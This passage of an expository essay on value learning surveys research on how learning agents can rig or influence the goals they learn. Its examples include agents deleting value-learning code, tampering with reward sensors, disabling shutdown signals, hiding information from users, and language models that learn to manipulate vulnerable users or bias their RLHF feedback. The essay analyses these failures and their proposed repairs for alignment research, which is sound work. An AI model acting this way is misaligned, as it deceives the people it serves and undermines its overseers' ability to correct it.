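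The candidate utility functions also need a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the choices of an agent that has only that function, but in a pool it gives the function ten times the influence. Suppose the drone is 90% sure that the customer is at home, but the workplace function gives 10 for a correct delivery instead of 1. Flying home is worth 0.9 and flying to the workplace is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the drone goes to the workplace. Designers could force every function onto a scale from 0 to 1, but then a function that depends only on napkins would count as much as one that depends on lives. Soares notes that such problems strongly resemble the problem of combining votes.

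One early reader of Dewey's paper complained that a designer can always hide a framework's problems in parts "to be filled in later", and that this paper leaves two probability functions unspecified. The reader admitted that a rival decision theory they preferred had a similar gap. I think the complaint is fair about how much Dewey solved. Designers can use his rule once they have a good P2, but specifying P2 now involves almost all of the difficulty of describing human values.

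### Short horizons

No real machine can sum over every possible history to the end of its life. Looking only a few steps ahead is an obvious shortcut, but it gives the agent a reason to alter itself.

Suppose the agent looks three steps ahead. At step 1 it cares about steps 1 to 3. At step 2 it will care about steps 2 to 4, so it may sacrifice something at step 3 to do better at step 4. At step 1, the agent sees that sacrifice only as a loss. It would therefore like to change itself to look only two steps ahead at step 2 and one step ahead at step 3. Hibbard's proof that an agent keeps its program does not rule this out, because this agent judges futures by a different standard at each step.

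Any planner with a moving horizon has this problem, but a value learner can also undervalue asking questions. If the customer's answer would arrive after the horizon, the drone's plan accounts for the downside of asking but none of the benefit.

### Bostrom, Soares and Sotala

Bostrom's book brought value learning to a much wider audience. Chapter 12 describes an agent with a prior over possible worlds and, for each world, a distribution over which values are correct there. Most of the proposals that *Superintelligence 21* lists from the chapter are attempts to define "correct". One, from Christiano, defines the right values as those that a particular simulated person would report after thinking about them with a great deal of computing power. Bostrom's own "Hail Mary" has the AI adopt the values of AIs elsewhere in the universe. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* cites the chapter and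 calls a solution to value learning "vital".

Soares studied a more ordinary design, in which labeled examples adjust the ratings that a system gives to outcomes. Suppose the system gives high ratings to worlds full of happy-looking animatronics and predicts that more training data will lower those ratings. It may delete its value-learning code if it can, because doing so leads to more animatronics. Like the drone that refuses to ask, the system mistakenly judges a future change in its ratings by its present ratings. Dewey's rule avoids this mistake in theory, but a system that stores its current ratings and acts on them does not follow it.

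Soares also described how a learned goal could fail when the agent's model of the world changes. Programmers might train a system to make diamond by labeling outcomes according to how many carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system then adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no "carbon atoms" in its new model. It would become indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely, and act on the tiny chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere.

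Asking questions worked well for the drone, but it becomes difficult when the agent doesn't know which questions matter. Soares imagined a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether happy people need brains only after the programmers have lost interest.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objected to the value learner's pool of utility functions. Nobody had satisfactorily defined the human values that these agents were supposed to learn, and Sotala thought utility functions were a poor substitute because they record what a person chooses but not why. In one experiment, children pointed at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they would receive the tray they did *not* point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five. A utility function fitted to these choices alone would wrongly rank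 two treats above five.

Reasons also matter when circumstances change. American law once gave landowners unlimited ownership of the space above their land. After the invention of the airplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala argued that a preference for unlimited ownership, without the reasons behind it, could not have guided that decision. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) similarly criticizes simple utility functions, and proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values.

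Sotala instead treated values as mental concepts that carry positive or negative feeling because the brain has linked them to reward. He acknowledged that the theory was not yet specific enough to make new predictions and did not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. A utility function can still depend on such details, so the objection does not refute Dewey's formula, but it suggests that a pool of simple functions would leave out the right one.

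### A value-learning method from 2026

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) fill in many of the parts that Dewey left open. They start with a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability. A neural network learns what each name means in a given setting from comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. A second algorithm infers from the behavior of a particular person or machine how much weight it gives to each value.

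In their example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, and so takes the highway. The problem of scale returns here, because if we measured efficiency in units a tenth as large, the totals would be −38 and −43.2, and a driver with the same weights would take the city route.

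The method assumes that someone has already identified the relevant values, that everyone means roughly the same thing by them, and that people choose rationally according to a weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on simulated agents. In a firefighting scenario with two values, professionalism and saving lives at any cost, it recovered the weights to within about 0.002. In these tests the algorithm was given the agents' decision rules, but in practice it would have to estimate them from examples of behavior.

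On a road network adapted from Shanghai's, the method reproduced the agents' routes perfectly but sometimes got their values wrong. One simulated driver gave a weight of 0 to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. Both sets of weights lead to the same best routes because fast roads also tend to save fuel, but they rank about 5% of randomly chosen pairs of routes differently.

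A value learner would keep both sets of weights in its pool and might ask the driver when the two led to different choices. This method outputs a single set and so discards the uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), systems that learn from human preferences typically do the same, training a reward model and then treating its predictions as the truth.

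The assumption of rational choice matters too, because people are often still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, proved that what an observer can infer then depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero, the observer can learn to pick good options by copying the person's last choice, but no method can reliably recover how much the person values the alternatives. For example, someone who settles on thrillers and stops watching comedies leaves the same viewing record whether they find comedies nearly as good or dreadful.

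The observer can learn more if the person sometimes chooses worse options, at a rate that falls exponentially as the options get worse. The choice frequencies then show how far apart the options are in value, provided that the observer knows how noisy the person's choices are. If someone picks thrillers three times as often as comedies, the inferred gap in value is ln 3, or about 1.1, at one noise level, and half that if the person's choices are twice as sensitive to value. A designer who builds P2 from human behavior has to choose between such models of the person, and the behavior alone may not show which is right.

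## Whether a value learner can steer what it learns

A value learner's actions affect what it observes, and P2 turns those observations into probabilities for its utility functions. An agent could therefore try to collect evidence for whichever goal is easiest to achieve. Dewey claims in a footnote that the agent cannot deliberately shift these probabilities. He assumes only that P obeys the axioms of probability.

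### When the footnote holds

Before it takes action a, the agent expects a utility function U to end up with probability

Σ_h P2(U | h) · P1(h | past, a)

If P1 and P2 come from one joint distribution over histories and utility functions, this sum equals P(U | past, a), which still contains the action a. The action drops out only if the agent's choice of action neither affects which utility function is right nor gives evidence about it.

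The probability axioms do not prevent a value learner from steering what it learns. They barely constrain P2, because multiplying any P1 by any P2 gives a joint distribution that obeys them. A designer who wants Dewey's guarantee has to start with a prior over utility functions that no action can change, then specify how likely each observation is if a given function is right. P1 has to use those likelihoods to predict observations, and P2 has to follow from them by Bayes' rule.

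Suppose the sandwich drone can text either "Home?" or "Work?", and a busy customer would answer "yes" to either. P1 predicts this correctly. P2 gives the home function probability 1 after a "yes" to "Home?", and the workplace function probability 1 after a "yes" to "Work?". P2 is a valid probability distribution for every history, but the drone can still choose its goal by choosing which question to ask. If the workplace is closer, it will ask "Work?". If the drone updated using the probabilities in P1, it would learn nothing from a "yes" it was certain to get.

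Now suppose the customer walks to whichever place the drone names. P2 should then follow the answer, since the sandwich should go where the customer is. But the drone's question determines where the customer goes, so the right utility function depends on the drone's action, and improving P2 will not help.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's rule, argues that even when the guarantee holds, it makes an agent safer only if we understand and trust the overall utility function that the agent maximizes.

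### Cake or Death

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a case where an agent's ability to foresee an answer is enough to create a problem. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), he considers an agent that gives probability one half to "cake is good" and one half to "death is good". It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which claim is right.

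Suppose the agent has worked out that they will answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and bake one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still give each view a weight of one half, so three deaths are worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. It therefore kills three people without asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to hear the answer.

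This agent judges each future by the weights it would have in that future, as Dewey's rule requires. The weights themselves are wrong, because an agent that is certain the programmers would say "cake", and that accepts their answer as decisive, should already believe that cake is right.

Armstrong turned this into a condition called "conservation of expected ethics". For every action and every utility function, the expected future probability that the function is right must equal its present probability. The agent can still learn, since an answer may move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers the two answers equally likely beforehand.

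The condition turned out to be too weak. Suppose an agent is equally unsure whether cake or death is the right thing to make. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. Without more moral information, it will choose the easier option, for an expected utility of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the harder option is right, it will make one of those, for a utility of 1. So it avoids the source. The condition does not rule this out, because cake and death are equally likely to be the harder option, so the expected probability that each is right stays at 0.5 whether or not the agent listens.

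Armstrong therefore required the equality to hold given any fact. If listening would reveal that the hard option is right, the agent must already believe that cake is right if cake is hard. It will then choose the hard option whether or not it listens, so it gains nothing by not listening. But Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent, and suspected the stronger condition might be too strong to be useful.

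Armstrong's alternative drops the probabilities and compensates the agent for each change of goal. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 from its present goal, and people want to give it a new goal from which it expects 4. When the goal changes, the agent receives the new utility function minus 4 plus 10. Its expected total is still 10, so it has no reason to block or cause the change. However, the agent will also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now.

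### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues gave a more general account in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). Their reward functions score complete histories, as Dewey's utility functions do, and their formula for the value of a plan has the same form as Dewey's rule.

They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of plan can change the expected reward function, meaning the average of the candidates weighted by their final probabilities. If no plan can change that average, the process is unriggable. An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter requirement:

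P2(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible environment and R is a reward function. Each environment determines how likely each reward function is, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Dewey's footnote depends on this structure.

The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask tells them to be. Banking is easier and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

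If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, since either parent gives an even chance of each career. But the child can still influence it, because when the parents would give different answers, the career depends on which parent the child asks.

In a chess example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black. The agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the flip it can reverse this so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, there is an even chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The process fails Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 because, given that the coin lands heads, the agent's action decides which color it wants to win.

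An agent with a riggable learning process can choose a plan that scores lower under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point under both reward functions by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. But under either reward function, asking the mother scores 1 point less than asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice.

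### The grid-world experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid version of the career example. The father stands one square from the start, and the mother two squares away in the opposite direction. Money and a stethoscope lie one step from the start. The money gives a banker a reward of 10, the stethoscope gives a doctor a reward of 1, and every turn reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives each career a probability of one half.

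The experimenters compared this standard learner with a counterfactual learner, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one.

| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard learner does | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
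| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin flip | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it does not know on what | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard learner already knows what the mother will say, but its P2 favors banking only after it has heard her, so it makes an unnecessary trip to her and back. In the second case, it avoids a question whose answer it knows, like the agent in Cake or Death. It values the money at 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.9, but the correct goal is to become a doctor, so its actual reward is −0.1.

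The third result depends on the experimenters' choice of the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the standard learner would have earned 5.2. The first two failures would have occurred with either parent as the authority, because the needless walk reduces the reward by 0.4 under either reward function, and in the second case both parents would have given the same answer.

### Restricting the agent's actions

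Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* contains a short proof that a value learner can become equivalent to a reward maximizer. When their agent observes reward r in state s, it concludes that the right utility function assigns r to s, and discards every candidate that doesn't. The remaining candidates all assign r to s, so their average is also r. The agent therefore values each outcome at the reward it observes, and chooses the same actions as a reward maximizer.

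For example, suppose a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as +1. Both score a neutral position as 0. The agent can lose on purpose and tamper with its reward sensor so that it reads 1. That reading rules out the first function, so the agent values the loss at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. P1 predicts the reading of 1 because of the tampering, but P2 interprets it as if the sensor had not been tampered with.

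Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid any action after which the two distributions over reward would differ. The agent's beliefs about utility imply that an accurate sensor would read 1 after a loss with probability 1/3. A sensor fixed to read 1 does so with certainty, so the agent may not fix it. Losing with an accurate sensor is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent stays in the neutral position.

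Everitt and Hutter proved that, under this restriction, an action cannot change the expected probability of any utility function, so the agent has no incentive to tamper. This is an advantage over writing a U that recognizes every way of tampering, because the designers do not have to list them. However, the proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two distributions agree whenever the sensor is honest, and Everitt and Hutter did not know how well the method would work if they differed slightly. If the pool includes a utility function that values the sensor reading itself, that function can still favor tampering.

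### Counterfactual learning

Another repair bases the goal on something the agent cannot affect. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, so it can write one itself. It would gain nothing by doing this if its goal were instead to maximize the function that someone *would have* written if we had never turned it on.

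The same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default plan, such as going straight to the mother. For each possible environment, the agent works out what the original process would have learned under that plan and adopts the result as its goal in that environment.

*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a related repair, in which the agent predicts changes to its goal using a model that leaves out the effects of its own actions. The post also proposes testing designs that learn from people by asking whether the agent would gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. A counterfactual learner would not, because its goal depends on what its instructors would have said if it had not changed their minds.

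The method can also ignore good corrections. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a counterfactual learner may disregard a real update if the user would not have made it under the default plan. Suppose a user sees the agent's first attempt at a garden and realizes they dislike hedges. The user would not have seen or objected to the hedges under a default plan of doing nothing, so the agent may keep planting them.

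### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues also analyze direct learning, which is closer to Dewey's original idea. The agent's goal is the user's intended reward function, which stays fixed, and anything the user says or does is evidence about it.

The test case is a grid world where the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for collecting rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward, and other squares let the agent change it directly. An ordinary reward maximizer changes the reward so that both rocks and diamonds are valuable, then collects both. A direct learner that trusts the user goes to them as soon as possible, then collects diamonds.

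Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, a direct learner's only reason to influence the user's data is to make it more informative, so the agent has no reason to make the data point to an easier goal. The assumptions are that the data does not directly change the rest of the world, that the intended reward does not depend on the data, and that nothing affects both the intended reward and how the world behaves.

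However, the designers have to specify how likely each piece of user data is under each possible goal, including when the agent has tampered with the data. If they get this wrong, observations will not reveal the mistake, as with P2, and the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Counterfactual learning avoids this difficulty if the agent can learn how the user's updates come about and predict what they would have been under the default plan.

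Wanting better information can also lead to bad behavior. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied a subtler case, in which an assistant shares a person's goal but has to learn what it is. They proved that the assistant's best plan can involve hiding information from that person. For instance, if a shopper always buys the cheaper of two coats, an assistant might hide the prices to find out which style they prefer. This incentive disappears if the shopper can tell the assistant their preference.

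### Goals that people can change later

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it is running will "almost certainly be riggable". To make a process uninfluenceable, its designers must settle in advance what counts as evidence, down to what "asking" and "parent" mean. Designers usually want to be able to change a system later because they expect to get such things wrong. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

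Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead gives a method for making an agent accept changes to its goal. The method first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to try to block updates in other ways. The agent's new reward for each action is the value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them.

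Suppose a robot can go straight to its target or first disable its shutdown signal. Going straight is worth 10 if the robot refuses to shut down on the way, while disabling the signal first is worth 9 because of the detour. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting shutdown earns 10.1, the highest reward available. The robot considers only this immediate reward, so the possibility that a shutdown will stop it from reaching the target does not affect its choice.

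Hudson proved that the method works for almost any goal without making the agent worse at pursuing it. But the agent can still block updates in ways that don't reduce its reward. It also lacks the drone's reason to ask questions, because the new reward for each action is calculated as if the original goal would never change.

### Evidence from language models

Language models already influence the feedback that people use to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed that a model's answers can distort this process.

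They fine-tuned a model so that, on certain prompts, its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time, but a preference model trained on these rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. After the fine-tuned model was trained further on the rankings, the share of its answers that contained "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. Human judges in a survey also tended to prefer answers with the word.

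This is a failure of P2, because the rankings recorded which answer was better but not why, so the preference model learned to reward the word as well as the quality. The experiment shows that a system can shift what its trainers learn about their own preferences without deceiving any of them, but not that a model would plan to do so, since Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and the word into the model. In a simpler setup that picked the highest-scoring of several answers, the same effect amplified brand promotion, political propaganda and talk of self-preservation. Existing countermeasures did not fully solve the problem without making the answers worse.

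In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models were not designed to manipulate anyone, but even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. These models maximize approval, so they are closer to Dewey's reward maximizers than to his value learners. But a value learner that treated approval as reliable evidence of what users value would have the same incentive to manipulate them.

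All these repairs are harder to apply when the agent changes what people actually want, as when the customer walked wherever the drone suggested. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting each action change both the state of the world and the person's reward function. It finds that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence in this setting. If a video service gets someone to prefer short clips, their later choices accurately reflect a preference that the service created.

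*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting such influence instead of trying to eliminate it. It compares how a person's preferences develop under the system's influence with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. It then limits how far the system may shift preferences in any one step and in total. Someone still has to choose the baseline and decide how much influence is acceptable.
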